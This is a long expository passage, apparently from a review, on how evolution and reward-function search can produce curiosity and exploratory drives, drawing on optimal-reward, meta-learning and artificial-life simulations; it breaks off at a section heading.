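In the second experiment, a bird looks for worms on a 3-by-3 grid. The three rows are corridors separated by walls, and the bird can change rows only at the left end. One worm sits at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors. The bird sees a worm only when it is on the same square.

This bird plans by counting what has followed each action in each situation, using the counts as probabilities and choosing the action with the highest expected reward. But it treats what it currently sees as all there is to know, so it can't take into account that it has just checked a corridor and found it empty.

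The researchers searched over reward functions of the form

r = β_F × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took two steps ago scores 0.5 on the second term, and one it took a hundred steps ago scores 0.99. The weights β_F and β_c determine how much the bird cares about eating and about doing what it hasn't done lately. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps, over 200 sampled environments.

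| Reward function | β_F (eating) | β_c (not recently tried) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating typically finds one worm and then gets stuck. Until its first meal, it rates every action as equally worthless and wanders at random. After the meal, it estimates from its counts that worms turn up at the end of the corridor where it ate, so it keeps going back, but the next worm is always somewhere else. Each failed trip lowers the estimated chance of a worm there, but never to zero, and the bird has no evidence of food anywhere else.

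With the best weights, the bird has the same faulty beliefs about worms, but repeating an action soon becomes less rewarding than trying another. The bird gets 0.40 more reward for an action it last took ten steps ago than for one it took two steps ago, and this difference is nearly three times the reward for eating. It therefore checks one corridor after another, and the small reward for eating is enough to make it stop when it finds a worm. The bird has to explore for as long as it lives because the worms keep moving, whereas in most applications of reinforcement learning, exploration ends once the agent knows its surroundings.

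The gap between 1.09 and 408.7 exaggerates the benefit. Unlike the agent in Boxes, the bird always takes the action it thinks is best and never tries one at random, so it had no other way to get unstuck. A fairer comparison is with the random bird, and the best reward function led to almost seven times as many worms as that bird ate. The researchers also supplied the "not recently tried" term because they expected systematic exploration to help. The search found how much weight to give that term relative to eating, but it did not have to discover that novelty was worth rewarding.

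### Different limits, different rewards

If a reward function makes up for a weakness in the learner, it should help less as the weakness disappears. Sorg and colleagues tested this on the same grid by letting the bird see the worm from anywhere but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. When the worm is five steps away, a bird that can plan only three steps ahead finds no reward in any direction and again moves at random.

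The researchers searched for the best reward function at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan at all, so the reward function makes no difference. At a depth of 8 or more it can plan its way to the worm from every square, and rewarding it only for eating worked as well as any other reward. At depths in between, a reward for actions it hadn't tried recently helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

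They also compared the original short-sighted bird with one that remembered which corridors it had checked. Over 200,000 steps, the short-sighted bird with the best reward function ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps, and the bird with the memory ate about 115. A taste for novelty therefore made up for a good part of what the short-sighted bird lost through its poor memory, but not all of it.

A reward function that compensates for one weakness may be useless against another. In a third environment, the squares in the middle form a dark room where the agent can't tell which of two squares it is on. Agents rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and coming out on the side where they had gone in. The best reward function here gave a strong negative weight, −0.963, to situations in which the agent's predictions had been unreliable. The agent then took the long way round and ate about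 90 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 14. A program that seeks out prediction errors would have headed for the room. The optimal reward function for a limited learner can therefore be an aversion to what the agent can't predict, rather than a form of curiosity.

The weights did not have to be exact. With a reward function selected for the dark room, the agent got 78 worms per 1,000 steps in a new environment where a fan blew it back, compared with 81 with the reward function selected for that environment. The researchers had designed all these environments themselves, but a suitable reward function also sped up learning on Acrobot, a standard test in which the agent has to swing up a two-part arm.

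### A taste for eating

Four years earlier, Samuelson and Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion in economics, where the question is why people get utility from anything besides descendants. Their agent makes one decision, whether to take an opportunity to eat. It will survive to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it refuses. Both vary from case to case, since the food may lie near a predator or a drought may make hunger more dangerous. The agent receives a signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of eating has a utility of y whatever happens afterwards. The agent therefore eats if

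y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0

If the agent reads its signals correctly, the best value of y is zero. It will already eat when eating improves its chances, so a liking for food could only make it eat when eating doesn't help.

Now suppose it knows p exactly, but its signal about q is worthless. The signal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while the true value of q is always 1/3. If p is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and d is the difference between the agent's two estimates, the true advantage of eating is on average

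1/6 + d/2

When the two estimates are equal, d is zero and eating is still better by 1/6. The advantage disappears only at d = −1/3. An agent with y = 1/3 is undecided at that point, so selection would favour y = 1/3.

An animal's liking for food corrects its error about the value of food and does not measure that value. An animal that already enjoys sex and knows which behaviour leads to it gains nothing from also enjoying courtship. Where an animal's own judgement is almost worthless, the urge should be nearly irresistible. For example, we can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that we hardly ever have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

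Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust what an agent likes much more easily than it can improve the agent's beliefs. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour the right amount of liking, however complicated the effects of carrots may be. Building knowledge of vitamin A and all its consequences into a brain would take an enormous number of coordinated changes. For the same reason, selection might give the bird a taste for novelty before a better memory, although Sorg and colleagues did not compare what each would require.

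The agent in the economic model does not learn, and its taste for eating improves its immediate decision. In Boxes, the agent does learn, and the reward for opening boxes improves what it learns, though the benefit may come thousands of steps later.

### Why shaping rewards cannot do the same work

Engineers also add rewards to help a slow learner, for instance a bonus for getting closer to a target. The risk is that the agent pursues the bonus and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the shaping reward

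γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. An addition of this form never changes which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may change it unless one knows more about the environment.

Under this rule, a shaping reward in Boxes does not give the agent a lasting reward for opening boxes. Let the potential be 1 when a box is half-open and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Opening a box then earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. On the next step, the box is fully open and the agent receives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is −0.99 after discounting. The two cancel out, so over the first half, when the boxes are empty, an agent that opens them ends up no better off than one that stands still. The best reward function found in the search gives the agent 0.04 for each opening, with no later deduction.

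Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards learns exactly as it would if it had instead started with different estimates of its actions' value. Experience gradually overwrites those estimates, but Singh and colleagues argue that in the step condition, a shaping reward for handling boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food to be useful. Shaping would also fail in Foraging, because the bird's best plan, given its mistaken beliefs, is to return to the empty corridor, and shaping rewards are designed not to change the best plan.

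A shaping reward would be sufficient for an agent that lived long enough in a stable environment to learn the best policy anyway. Selection acts on an agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning.

### A matter of degree

On this account, eating and exploring are rewarding for the same ultimate reason. Psychologists nevertheless distinguish intrinsic motivation from extrinsic motivation, which comes from specific consequences such as food. Barto and colleagues argue that the brain generates all reward signals and that most of them depend on conditions both inside and outside the animal, so they reject the idea that extrinsic rewards come from outside and intrinsic ones from inside. For example, food is more rewarding when an animal is hungry, and a curious animal needs something to be curious about.

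Singh and colleagues propose that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour is connected with evolutionary success. We call a reward extrinsic when the connection is more direct and intrinsic when it is less direct, but there is no sharp boundary between the two. Sex is more directly connected with reproduction than childhood play is, but each is only a predictor of evolutionary success.

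Another experiment from 2009 supports the claim that there is no sharp boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, but it also shows a weakness in using how directly a behaviour contributes to fitness as the measure. The agent lives on the same grid as in Boxes, with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to its fitness, but it can't eat while thirsty. Of 3,240 reward functions, all those that did better than the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, and agents with too large a penalty spent their time drinking. The researchers present the reward for water as extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes as intrinsic. Yet drinking and opening a box contribute to fitness equally directly in these two worlds, since both only make eating possible.

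The two main experiments also differ in a way that directness doesn't capture. The reward in Boxes is a fixed preference for one kind of object, while the reward in Foraging depends on what the individual bird has recently done. The Foraging reward is much closer to what people mean by curiosity, regardless of how closely either reward is tied to fitness.

### From a search to evolution

Singh and colleagues tested reward functions on newly made agents and kept the one with the highest average fitness. Their agents had no parents or offspring and did not compete, unlike the simulated populations that other researchers have built. The result indicates which reward functions selection would favour if they arose, but not whether mutation and inheritance would ever produce them. Samuelson and Swinkels are optimistic that they would, because in their model fitness improves steadily as the liking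 for food approaches its best value, so small mutations are enough. This argument applies only when a suitable reward already exists in some form. The simulated bird's reward function relied on a built-in record of when it had last taken each action, which a real bird would have had to evolve.

Later methods search for reward functions more efficiently. Barto and colleagues mention a program that breeds reward functions by recombining pieces of code, and *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a way to adjust the reward function during the agent's lifetime. The second method has no counterpart in natural selection, which can act only on what an animal passes on.

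None of the agents in these experiments generated a goal. An agent that runs to a closed box has learned that running there is valuable, but like a robot arm with only a curiosity reward, it has no description of an outcome to aim for. The experiments are therefore evidence that selection can favour exploratory drives, but they don't show whether it can favour goal-setting. R_A may include any function of the agent's history, so it could reward an agent for reaching goals it had chosen, but the searches in Boxes and Foraging did not include such reward functions.

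## Which environments make self-directed exploration worth its cost?

An animal that explores uses energy, loses time it could spend feeding, and may meet a predator. In Boxes, agents gave up nothing by opening empty boxes, because no food was available for the first half of their lives. Elsewhere, whether a preference for exploring raises fitness depends on the environment and on what else the animal could do.

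Consider three birds with different strategies:

- **Inborn behaviour.** The first bird hatches with a fixed way of feeding, such as pecking seeds off the ground.
- **Learning from rewards as they arrive.** The second tries things when it is hungry and repeats whatever fed it.
- **Practising self-set goals.** The third spends its youth trying to pull, drop and wedge open objects, before it knows whether any of this will ever get it food.

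The second bird also explores, because it has to try a food before it can learn from it. A condition that favours exploration in general may therefore not favour the third bird over the second.

### A small cost-benefit model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An animal with inborn behaviour earns *a* units of food per step throughout a life of *T* steps. An explorer earns nothing for the first *E* steps and then *b* per step. Their totals are aT and b(T − E), so exploring pays when

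T > Eb / (b − a)

With a = 1, b = 1.5 and E = 200, the threshold is 600 steps. After 200 steps the explorer is 200 units behind. It then gains half a unit per step on the other animal, so it needs another 400 steps to catch up. In a life of 1,000 steps, the explorer earns 1,200 units and the other animal earns 1,000.

Now suppose each exploratory step adds a 0.001 risk of death. About 82 per cent of explorers then survive all 200 steps, so the average falls to about 982 and inborn behaviour is better. The table shows this and other changes to the same example.

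| Change to the example | Inborn behaviour earns | Explorer earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Life lasts only 500 steps | 500 | 450 |
| Each exploratory step adds a 0.001 risk of death | 1,000 | 982 |
| The explorer's knowledge goes out of date halfway through life | 1,000 | 900 |
| Inborn behaviour suits half of all generations and earns 0.4 per step in the rest | 700 | 1,200 |

A longer life can make up for the danger, but it would have to last about 1,077 steps instead of 600. Like danger, energy use reduces the benefit of exploring. If each exploratory step used one unit of food, the explorer would have no advantage at 1,000 steps.

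The model treats both kinds of learner alike, but they need different things. The second bird can learn only when rewards are available, while the third can practise without them. With that difference added, the conditions sort as follows:

| Condition | Why it matters | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Change between generations, stability within a life | Inborn behaviour is often wrong, but what an animal learns stays useful | Either kind of learning |
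| Long life | There is more time to use what was learned | Either kind of learning |
| Protected early period | Time spent practising costs little | Practising self-set goals |
| Rare or delayed rewards | Learning from rewards is slow | Practising, or inborn behaviour if life is short |
| Skills that combine | A few skills are enough for many tasks | Practising, if the animal can learn the skills separately |
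| Unknown later tasks | Neither inborn behaviour nor past rewards point to the right skills | Practising self-set goals |
| Low risk and energy cost | Exploring uses up less of what it later earns | Either kind of learning |

Researchers have tested the first two conditions more directly than the rest.

### When is it better not to learn?

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) works out when learning beats fixed behaviour in a simple world. An agent chooses between two options *T* times in its life. One always gives a reward of 0. The other gives an average reward μ that is constant within each life but differs between lives, following a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p. Individual rewards vary around μ with a standard deviation of σ_l, so the agent may need many trials to estimate it.

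The best strategy is to try the uncertain option *n* times, then stay with whichever option looks better. The expected total is

−n + E[ (T − n) × μ × P(estimate of μ is above 0) ]

The first term is the cost of the trials, each of which loses 1 on average. The second is what the agent earns in the rest of its life if it adopts the uncertain option. Without any noise, a single trial reveals μ, and the formula gives these results:

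| σ_p | Chance that the uncertain option is better | Shortest life in which a trial pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 237 choices |
| 1 | 16% | 14 choices |
| 2 | 31% | 4 choices |

A fourfold increase in the variation between lives thus shortens the necessary lifetime by a factor of about 60.

Noise is a second reason not to learn, so a difficult, variable world doesn't automatically favour learners. If payoffs fluctuate too much, an agent can't learn in time which option is better, even when knowing would benefit it greatly. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that behaviour should be inborn if it works in every generation or would take too long to learn.

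They then trained neural networks on many such lives. This is meta-reinforcement learning, which has the same two levels as the search for optimal reward functions. A slow outer process adjusts a network across many tasks, and the network uses its memory to adapt within each one. The trained networks explored much when the formula predicts they should. Near the boundary between the two regimes, 1,000 networks trained under identical conditions, but with different random starting points, split into two groups. One group never tried the uncertain option, and the other explored and learned. If natural selection can also lead to either strategy, two species in the same environment could end up with different ones by chance.

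A second experiment varied how long agents lived. The agent walked around a 6-by-6 grid with three invisible objects and returned to the start each time it reached one. The least valuable object was in the same place in every life, while the middle one had five possible locations and the most valuable one had eleven. Agents trained for short lives always went to the least valuable object. With longer lives, agents searched for the middle object, and with still longer lives, for the most valuable one. When too little time remained to reach their usual object, they switched to an easier one.

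These agents had adapted to a particular lifespan and did worse the more that lifespan changed. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar dependence on age from a search for learning rules that take account of how much of a lifetime has passed. The rules shifted from optimism to pessimism as training went on. In reinforcement learning, optimism usually means rating uncertain options highly, which encourages an agent to try them.

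### Curiosity from repeated lives

Lange and Sprekeler's agents inherited a way of behaving, whereas those in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) inherited only a reward function. The paper extended Singh and colleagues' search for optimal reward functions, replacing their exhaustive comparison of candidates with a neural network that calculates rewards from everything the agent has experienced. Each new agent started with random behaviour and learned from these rewards. The researchers adjusted the network to increase the external reward that agents collected over a whole lifetime.

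In one environment, each life consisted of 200 attempts to find an invisible goal, which stayed in place during a life but moved between lives. The learned reward function encouraged agents to visit places they hadn't been until they found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. A standard novelty bonus also encouraged exploration, but it continued to do so after agents had found the goal, which interfered with returning to it. The learned function rewarded novelty without anyone having specified that it should, so this is better evidence for the evolution of curiosity than Foraging, where the researchers supplied the novelty term themselves.

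The learned rewards could also discourage exploration. In another environment, the value of object A varied between −1 and 1 from life to life, C was worth between 0 and 0.5, and B was never worth more than 0. The reward function led agents to try A and C once each and then stay with the better one, but discouraged them from ever trying B. Nothing an agent could learn about B would have made it the best choice, so its uncertain payoff was not enough to make it worth investigating.

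The environment doesn't have to be completely stable within a life. In a third environment, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes in a life of 1,000. The learned reward function began to penalise the current favourite a few episodes before each swap, which made the agents' behaviour more varied and helped them adjust. This worked because the swaps came at regular intervals, and the reward function could not have anticipated unpredictable ones.

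An inherited way of learning performed better than an inherited reward function when the body and task stayed the same as in training. But when the researchers swapped the effects of the movement commands, the inherited way of learning did badly, while new agents could still learn from the reward function because it specified what to aim for rather than which commands to send. An inherited reward function may therefore be useful to animals whose bodies change, even if inherited behaviour works faster in a body that stays the same.

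### Does exploration need its own reward?

The second bird may be able to learn to explore without curiosity. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, argue that an agent rewarded only for external success will explore if tasks recur, it remembers earlier attempts, and its training connects early information with later reward. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a language model, to choose among three options with unknown payoffs and to cross a grid with holes in it. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/*n*, so each task lasted *n* episodes on average. In the table, an agent acting at random scores 0 and an agent that knows the solution scores 1.

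| Average episodes per task | Three options | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Memory also mattered. When the agent could see only its last 32 tokens, the units in which the model reads its history, it chose among the three options no better than chance. The third condition mattered less. Agents trained to care only about the current episode still explored among the three options, though they scored 0.41 instead of 0.67 on the grid.

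The table reports success, which is only an indirect sign of exploration. When each task lasts one episode, an agent can't use what it discovered, so the bottom row would be low whether or not it explored. Rentschler and Roberts also trained the agents on records of random actions and filled their memory with more random experience before each test, so some of the exploring had already happened. The results show that external reward can teach an agent to use information and look for more, but they are weaker evidence that the agent would have started exploring unaided.

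In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) identify a situation where external reward fails to teach an agent to explore. Suppose one option is always better than average, but some others are even better. Early in training, an agent that finds the best option doesn't reliably choose it again, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then teaches it to avoid exploring, and without exploring it never learns to make good use of what it finds.

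Their remedy was to train two policies, one to earn as much reward as possible in a single episode and the other to explore. The exploring policy's training depended on how well the first policy did afterwards. The researchers combined the two only after training, when they chose how many episodes to explore before switching. In a test of the kind just described, the combination earned 127.7, compared with 56.1 for RL², a method that trains one policy on total reward. In two sets of mazes, it earned about 10 and 6 times as much as the best competing method. The competing methods improved when the researchers altered two of the three tests so that exploring no longer meant giving up early reward.

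Natural selection might run into the same obstacle. In the cost-benefit model with a life of 1,000 steps, an explorer must earn more than 1.25 per step after exploring to beat inborn behaviour. If exploring evolved before the ability to use discoveries well, early explorers might earn only 1.1 per step, or 880 in total, and die out. An exploratory drive could still spread if it began where exploring sacrificed little reward, perhaps in young animals. This is an extrapolation, since Norman and Clune trained individual networks and did not simulate a population.

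The value of a drive to explore depends on the environment. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared curiosity-driven and competence-driven exploration in simulated grids and found that neither was best in all of them. Random events and fatal dangers changed how well each worked. Investigating whatever it doesn't understand is safer for an animal that can recover from mistakes than for one that lives beside a cliff, which may do better to stay where it has control.

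### The Baldwin effect

Learning also influences which behaviours become inborn, through a process called the Baldwin effect. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that animals able to learn a useful behaviour could survive under new conditions long enough for inherited adaptations to evolve. If the conditions then stay the same, selection favours animals that need less learning. Over many generations, the behaviour can become largely inborn, even though no animal inherits what its parents learned.

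Suppose a way of opening nuts requires ten yes-or-no settings in the brain, and it works only if all ten are right. An animal with random inborn settings has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having them all right. Having nine right is no better than having none, so selection can't build up the correct settings gradually. But if an animal has five correct inborn settings and can vary the other five, it will guess the right combination in 32 tries on average. An animal with six correct inborn settings and four it can vary needs an average of only 16 tries, so it can start eating sooner. Learning therefore lets selection favour each additional correct inborn setting. This example is a smaller version of a problem that Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated in 1987.

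The first of these steps saves 16 tries. The last, from nine inborn settings to ten, saves only one, so selection for it is weak and some learning may remain. How far the process goes depends on how large the disadvantages of learning are. A learner loses time, makes mistakes, and has to grow and maintain the nervous system that learning requires.

In a stable environment, successful exploration can gradually remove the need to explore. But if the right settings change between generations, an inborn setting will often be wrong, and an animal that can't change it will never open a nut. Selection then keeps those settings open to learning.

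### Plasticity or evolvability?

A population can also cope with change without learning if offspring differ enough from their parents. Biologists call this capacity to adapt through mutation "evolvability", and an individual's ability to adjust to different conditions "plasticity". *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2022) simulates populations in which both can evolve.

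The simulated world has up to 100 habitats, or niches, arranged from south to north. A single number describes the conditions in each niche. The climate raises or lowers all these numbers together, and niches with higher numbers support more individuals. Each individual inherits its preferred conditions, its tolerance for other conditions, and a mutation rate. Its fitness in a niche is the height of a bell curve centred on its preferred conditions, and it can't survive more than two standard deviations away from them.

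Because the area under the fitness curve is fixed, an individual that tolerates a wider range of conditions is less fit in its ideal niche. Fitness there is about 4 for an individual with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.8 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5. But if conditions shift by 0.3, the first individual dies, while the fitness of the second drops only to 0.67.

Nisioti compared three ways of choosing parents. In the first, all individuals competed with one another on fitness. In the second, they competed only for places within each niche, and chance decided who reproduced. The third combined the two, so fitter individuals were more likely to reproduce but competed only within their niche. The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

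In a stable climate with one niche, tolerance shrank to almost nothing, as expected if it has only drawbacks. With many niches and a poor climate, it remained high as long as individuals competed within niches, because a tolerant individual could reproduce in several of them. Variation in space can therefore maintain plasticity even if nothing changes over time. The mutation rate fell to nearly zero in every stable climate.

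When the climate rose and fell regularly, populations under the combined form of selection could keep both tolerance and mutation rates high. With 100 niches, they survived small swings at any speed, but medium swings only if they were slow. Large swings wiped them out if they came too quickly. Populations under the other two forms of selection avoided extinction only when the swings were very small.

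In a climate that varied at random, populations with a single niche always died out. With many niches, competition within each niche helped populations survive noisier climates. Under the combined form of selection, tolerance and mutation rates stayed high. When chance alone decided who reproduced in each niche, tolerance was also high, but mutation rates were low.

An earlier study of virtual cells found that mutation handled slow environmental change and plasticity handled rapid change. Nisioti found no such division in regular climates. Which mechanism evolves therefore depends on the number of niches and the form of competition, as well as on how fast the environment changes.

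None of these individuals learns or explores. Their tolerance is fixed, and the model assumes its cost. The results support the general claim that variable environments can favour adaptable individuals, but they don't show whether such individuals would become curious, let alone set goals.

### Climate and human evolution

The simulations draw on a debate about human origins in East Africa's Rift Valley between about 7 and 2 million years ago. *Grounding an Ecological Theory of Artificial Intelligence in Human Evolution* (Nisioti, Jodogne-del Litto and Moulin-Frier, 2021) describes how explanations shifted from particular environmental changes to variability itself. According to the savannah hypothesis, a specific change in the environment favoured walking on two legs, which allowed our ancestors to migrate and live in new ways. The more recent framework of pulsed climate variability emphasises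 the complexity of an environment with an unstable climate, where food supplies and the threat from predators kept changing.

The variability selection hypothesis holds that strong fluctuations favoured adaptable species over specialists. The Red Queen hypothesis instead emphasises competition between species, which can force each to keep adapting even when the climate is steady. Nisioti's simulations didn't include this mutual adaptation, so we can't use them to work out how much of the pressure came from climate and how much from competitors.

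Nisioti and colleagues link the way an environment changes to the kind of behaviour it favours. A constant environment favours inborn behaviour. In a variable environment, animals may evolve inborn rules for switching between behaviours, such as eating roots when there is no fruit. Learning becomes useful when conditions change noticeably between generations but slowly within one. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, add that conditions must still be similar enough across generations for inborn behaviour to be of some use, since even a learner has to inherit something that makes learning possible.

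The 2021 framework mentions both intrinsic motivation and learning as products of the same conditions, so it doesn't explain why an animal that can learn from food would also need a drive to play. The historical evidence can't settle this either. Many species lived through the same climate changes without developing human abilities, and human evolution happened only once.

### What would make self-set goals worthwhile?

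The conditions that favour learning are not enough to favour self-directed exploration. Two more seem necessary. The animal must have a period when it can practise but rewards offer little guidance, and the skills it practises must be useful in later tasks that it can't foresee.

An extension of the earlier model, again with invented numbers, shows why both matter. Parents feed their young for the first 200 steps, when the young can earn nothing themselves, and adult life lasts another 800. Each of the five skills takes 40 steps to learn, and every task requires two of them. An animal with the right skills earns 1.5 per step, and one with inborn behaviour earns 1. An animal that learns only from rewards can't start learning until it is an adult, and it earns nothing while it learns.

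| Strategy | Adult life needs only two skills | Adult life needs all five skills |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn behaviour | 800 | 800 |
| Learning from rewards as they arrive | 1,080 | 900 |
| Practising all five skills early, at no cost | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Practising all five skills early, at 0.75 units of energy per step | 1,050 | 1,050 |

If practice uses energy, it is worthwhile only when an animal will face varied tasks later in life. An animal that will face a single task does better if it waits and then learns the two skills it needs. If the young could earn rewards from the start, the second bird would also begin learning early, and the third bird would lose much of its advantage.

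Five skills form ten pairs and ten skills form 45, so a modest amount of practice can prepare an animal for many tasks. The reward-driven learner can reuse its skills too, but it may never acquire them if only a complete pair brings food. If an untrained animal performs each skill correctly once in 100 attempts, it will get both right about once in 10,000. If it first practises each skill until it succeeds nine times in ten, it will get both right 81 per cent of the time.

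A simpler drive might be enough. If the same five skills were useful in every generation, selection could build in a taste for each, like the reward for opening boxes, and the animal wouldn't need to invent goals. A novelty seeker might try all five skills but lose interest once they became familiar. If each skill worked only half the time, using two together would succeed in only a quarter of attempts. Self-set goals have a clear advantage only when skills need repeated practice and the useful ones change too much for selection to build in a taste for each.

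Human culture may make self-directed exploration worthwhile. In *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, Eppe and Oudeyer (2021) discuss how people keep inventing tools, games and social rules and pass them on, so children have to master things that didn't exist when their ancestors evolved. Ants also live in complex societies, but Oudeyer points out that their social environment doesn't keep changing in this way. The argument better explains how the capacity for self-directed exploration could grow than how it began, because a culture of invention already requires inventive individuals. Children can also copy much of what they need from others, which reduces the benefit of discovering it themselves.

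*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes two experiments relevant to these conditions. In one, energy is limited, so an agent can't survive by repeating a single rewarding routine. In the other, an agent learns to control its movements through exploration before it begins to pursue goals, which would test whether early practice helps later goal-directed behaviour. To test whether selection favours practising first, researchers would also have to let the length of the practice period and the ability to set goals evolve.

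## What has evolved in simulated populations?

Some simulated agents live in populations where they eat, reproduce and die, unlike the agents in Boxes and Foraging. In these populations, a trait spreads only if its carriers leave more offspring.

The traits that offspring inherit determine what such a simulation can show. If offspring inherit a rule for acting, the simulation can show behaviour evolving. If they inherit a reward function and learn for themselves how to act, it can show a reward evolving. An evolved reward is an exploratory drive only if it spread because it made agents explore. Goal generation could evolve only if offspring inherited a mechanism that produces goals and that mechanism differed between individuals.

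### Early models

In the early 1990s, David Ackley and Michael Littman gave each simulated agent two neural networks. One rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned from rises and falls in that rating. Offspring inherited the rating network with mutations, so selection could change what agents treated as good. Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, say the rating network was meant to give rise to the agent's goal. If a goal is defined as a pair (z, R), however, what evolved was a reward, because the network is a single scoring function with no outcome that the agent could swap for another.

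Burtsev and colleagues' own agents lived on a line of 900 cells, where patches of grass appeared at random. The agents began with instincts to eat any grass they saw, mate with any neighbour and jump away when crowded. Their networks also received two motivations, calculated from their energy E and an optimal level E₀:

hunger = max(1 − E/E₀, 0)

urge to mate = min(2E/E₀, 1)

At a fifth of the optimal energy, hunger is 0.8 and the urge to mate is 0.4. At half the optimal energy, hunger is 0.5 and the urge to mate is 1. The connections from these two inputs started at zero, so the motivations had no effect until mutations changed the connections. When grass appeared in each cell with a probability of 1 in 200 per step, a population with motivations survived and one without them died out. Both died out with a tenth as much grass, and both survived with ten times as much. In populations with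 motivations, agents evolved to stop mating when their energy was low.

The paper calls this behaviour purposeful, but the researchers wrote the formulas for both motivations. Only the agents' responses to them evolved.

### Inherited rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, tested whether birth and death alone could shape what agents find rewarding. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a walled room and eat by touching food. Each agent's reward at every step is

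r = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_move × (force used)

A newborn inherits the two weights from its single parent, with random changes. Its neural network starts from random values, so each agent has to learn how to find food. Each item of food adds one unit of energy. Staying alive uses one unit every 1,000 steps, and moving uses more. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and there is no other measure of fitness.

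The researchers started with weights close to zero and ran each condition five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations in the baseline world. They changed where the food appeared and the size of the room, but kept the supply of food the same when they changed the room's size.

| World | Average life (steps) | Food eaten per step | Evolved reward for food | Evolved reward for movement |
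|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small room | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
| Food clustered at the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Baseline | 6,310 | 0.0010 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Large room | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than baseline |
| Food cluster that moves | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Much as in baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

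Where food was easy to find, agents survived regardless of what they found rewarding, so selection had little effect on the weights. Where food was scarce, a strong liking for it evolved every time. Conditions could also be too harsh for anything to evolve. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy used by movement in the baseline world, all ten test populations died out within about a million steps.

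The positive reward for movement surprised the researchers, because moving wastes energy. They guess that it helps newborns, which must move before they can discover that food is rewarding, and that it becomes a hindrance once an agent knows how to forage. If so, it would be an exploratory drive, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, the weights also drifted towards the extremes when the researchers applied the same mutations without selection, so a large positive value in two runs out of five may be partly due to chance. Second, the reward doesn't depend on where the agent goes, so an agent that spins on the spot earns as much as one that crosses the room with the same force.

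The result with moving food is another reason for caution. The reward for movement was mostly negative, even though the food cluster shifted to another corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items and life was about as hard as in the baseline world. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that learning matters more when food is concentrated in certain places, which favours rewards that save energy. A changing environment can therefore select against a crude incentive to move, even if it selects for learning.

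A reward can also persist without being useful, so we can't infer that an inherited preference helped its owners just because they have it. In another experiment, some of the food was poisonous, and agents lost energy when they ate it. In most runs, the agents still evolved a positive reward for eating it, though a smaller one than for normal food.

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added a second species that hunts the first. Both species inherited reward weights for eating, moving, and being close to prey and to predators. Each newborn again learned its behaviour from scratch. This time the prey evolved a positive reward for movement in all five runs, after more than 470 generations in each. Chance is a less likely explanation here, but the researchers could not tell whether selection favoured exploration or just constant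 movement, which might, for instance, make prey harder to catch. Among predators, the movement weight was positive in some runs and negative in others.

The results on fear are clearer. An animal can't learn from being eaten, so a fear of predators has to be inborn. In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for being near a predator. In the other two they evolved a positive one, together with a strong reward for staying near other prey. One population split into a lineage that relied more on grouping and another that relied more on escape. Fear was stronger when predators had wider mouths and could catch prey more easily. Agents did not evolve a fear of motionless pits that drained ten units of their energy.

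### Rewards that mothers revise

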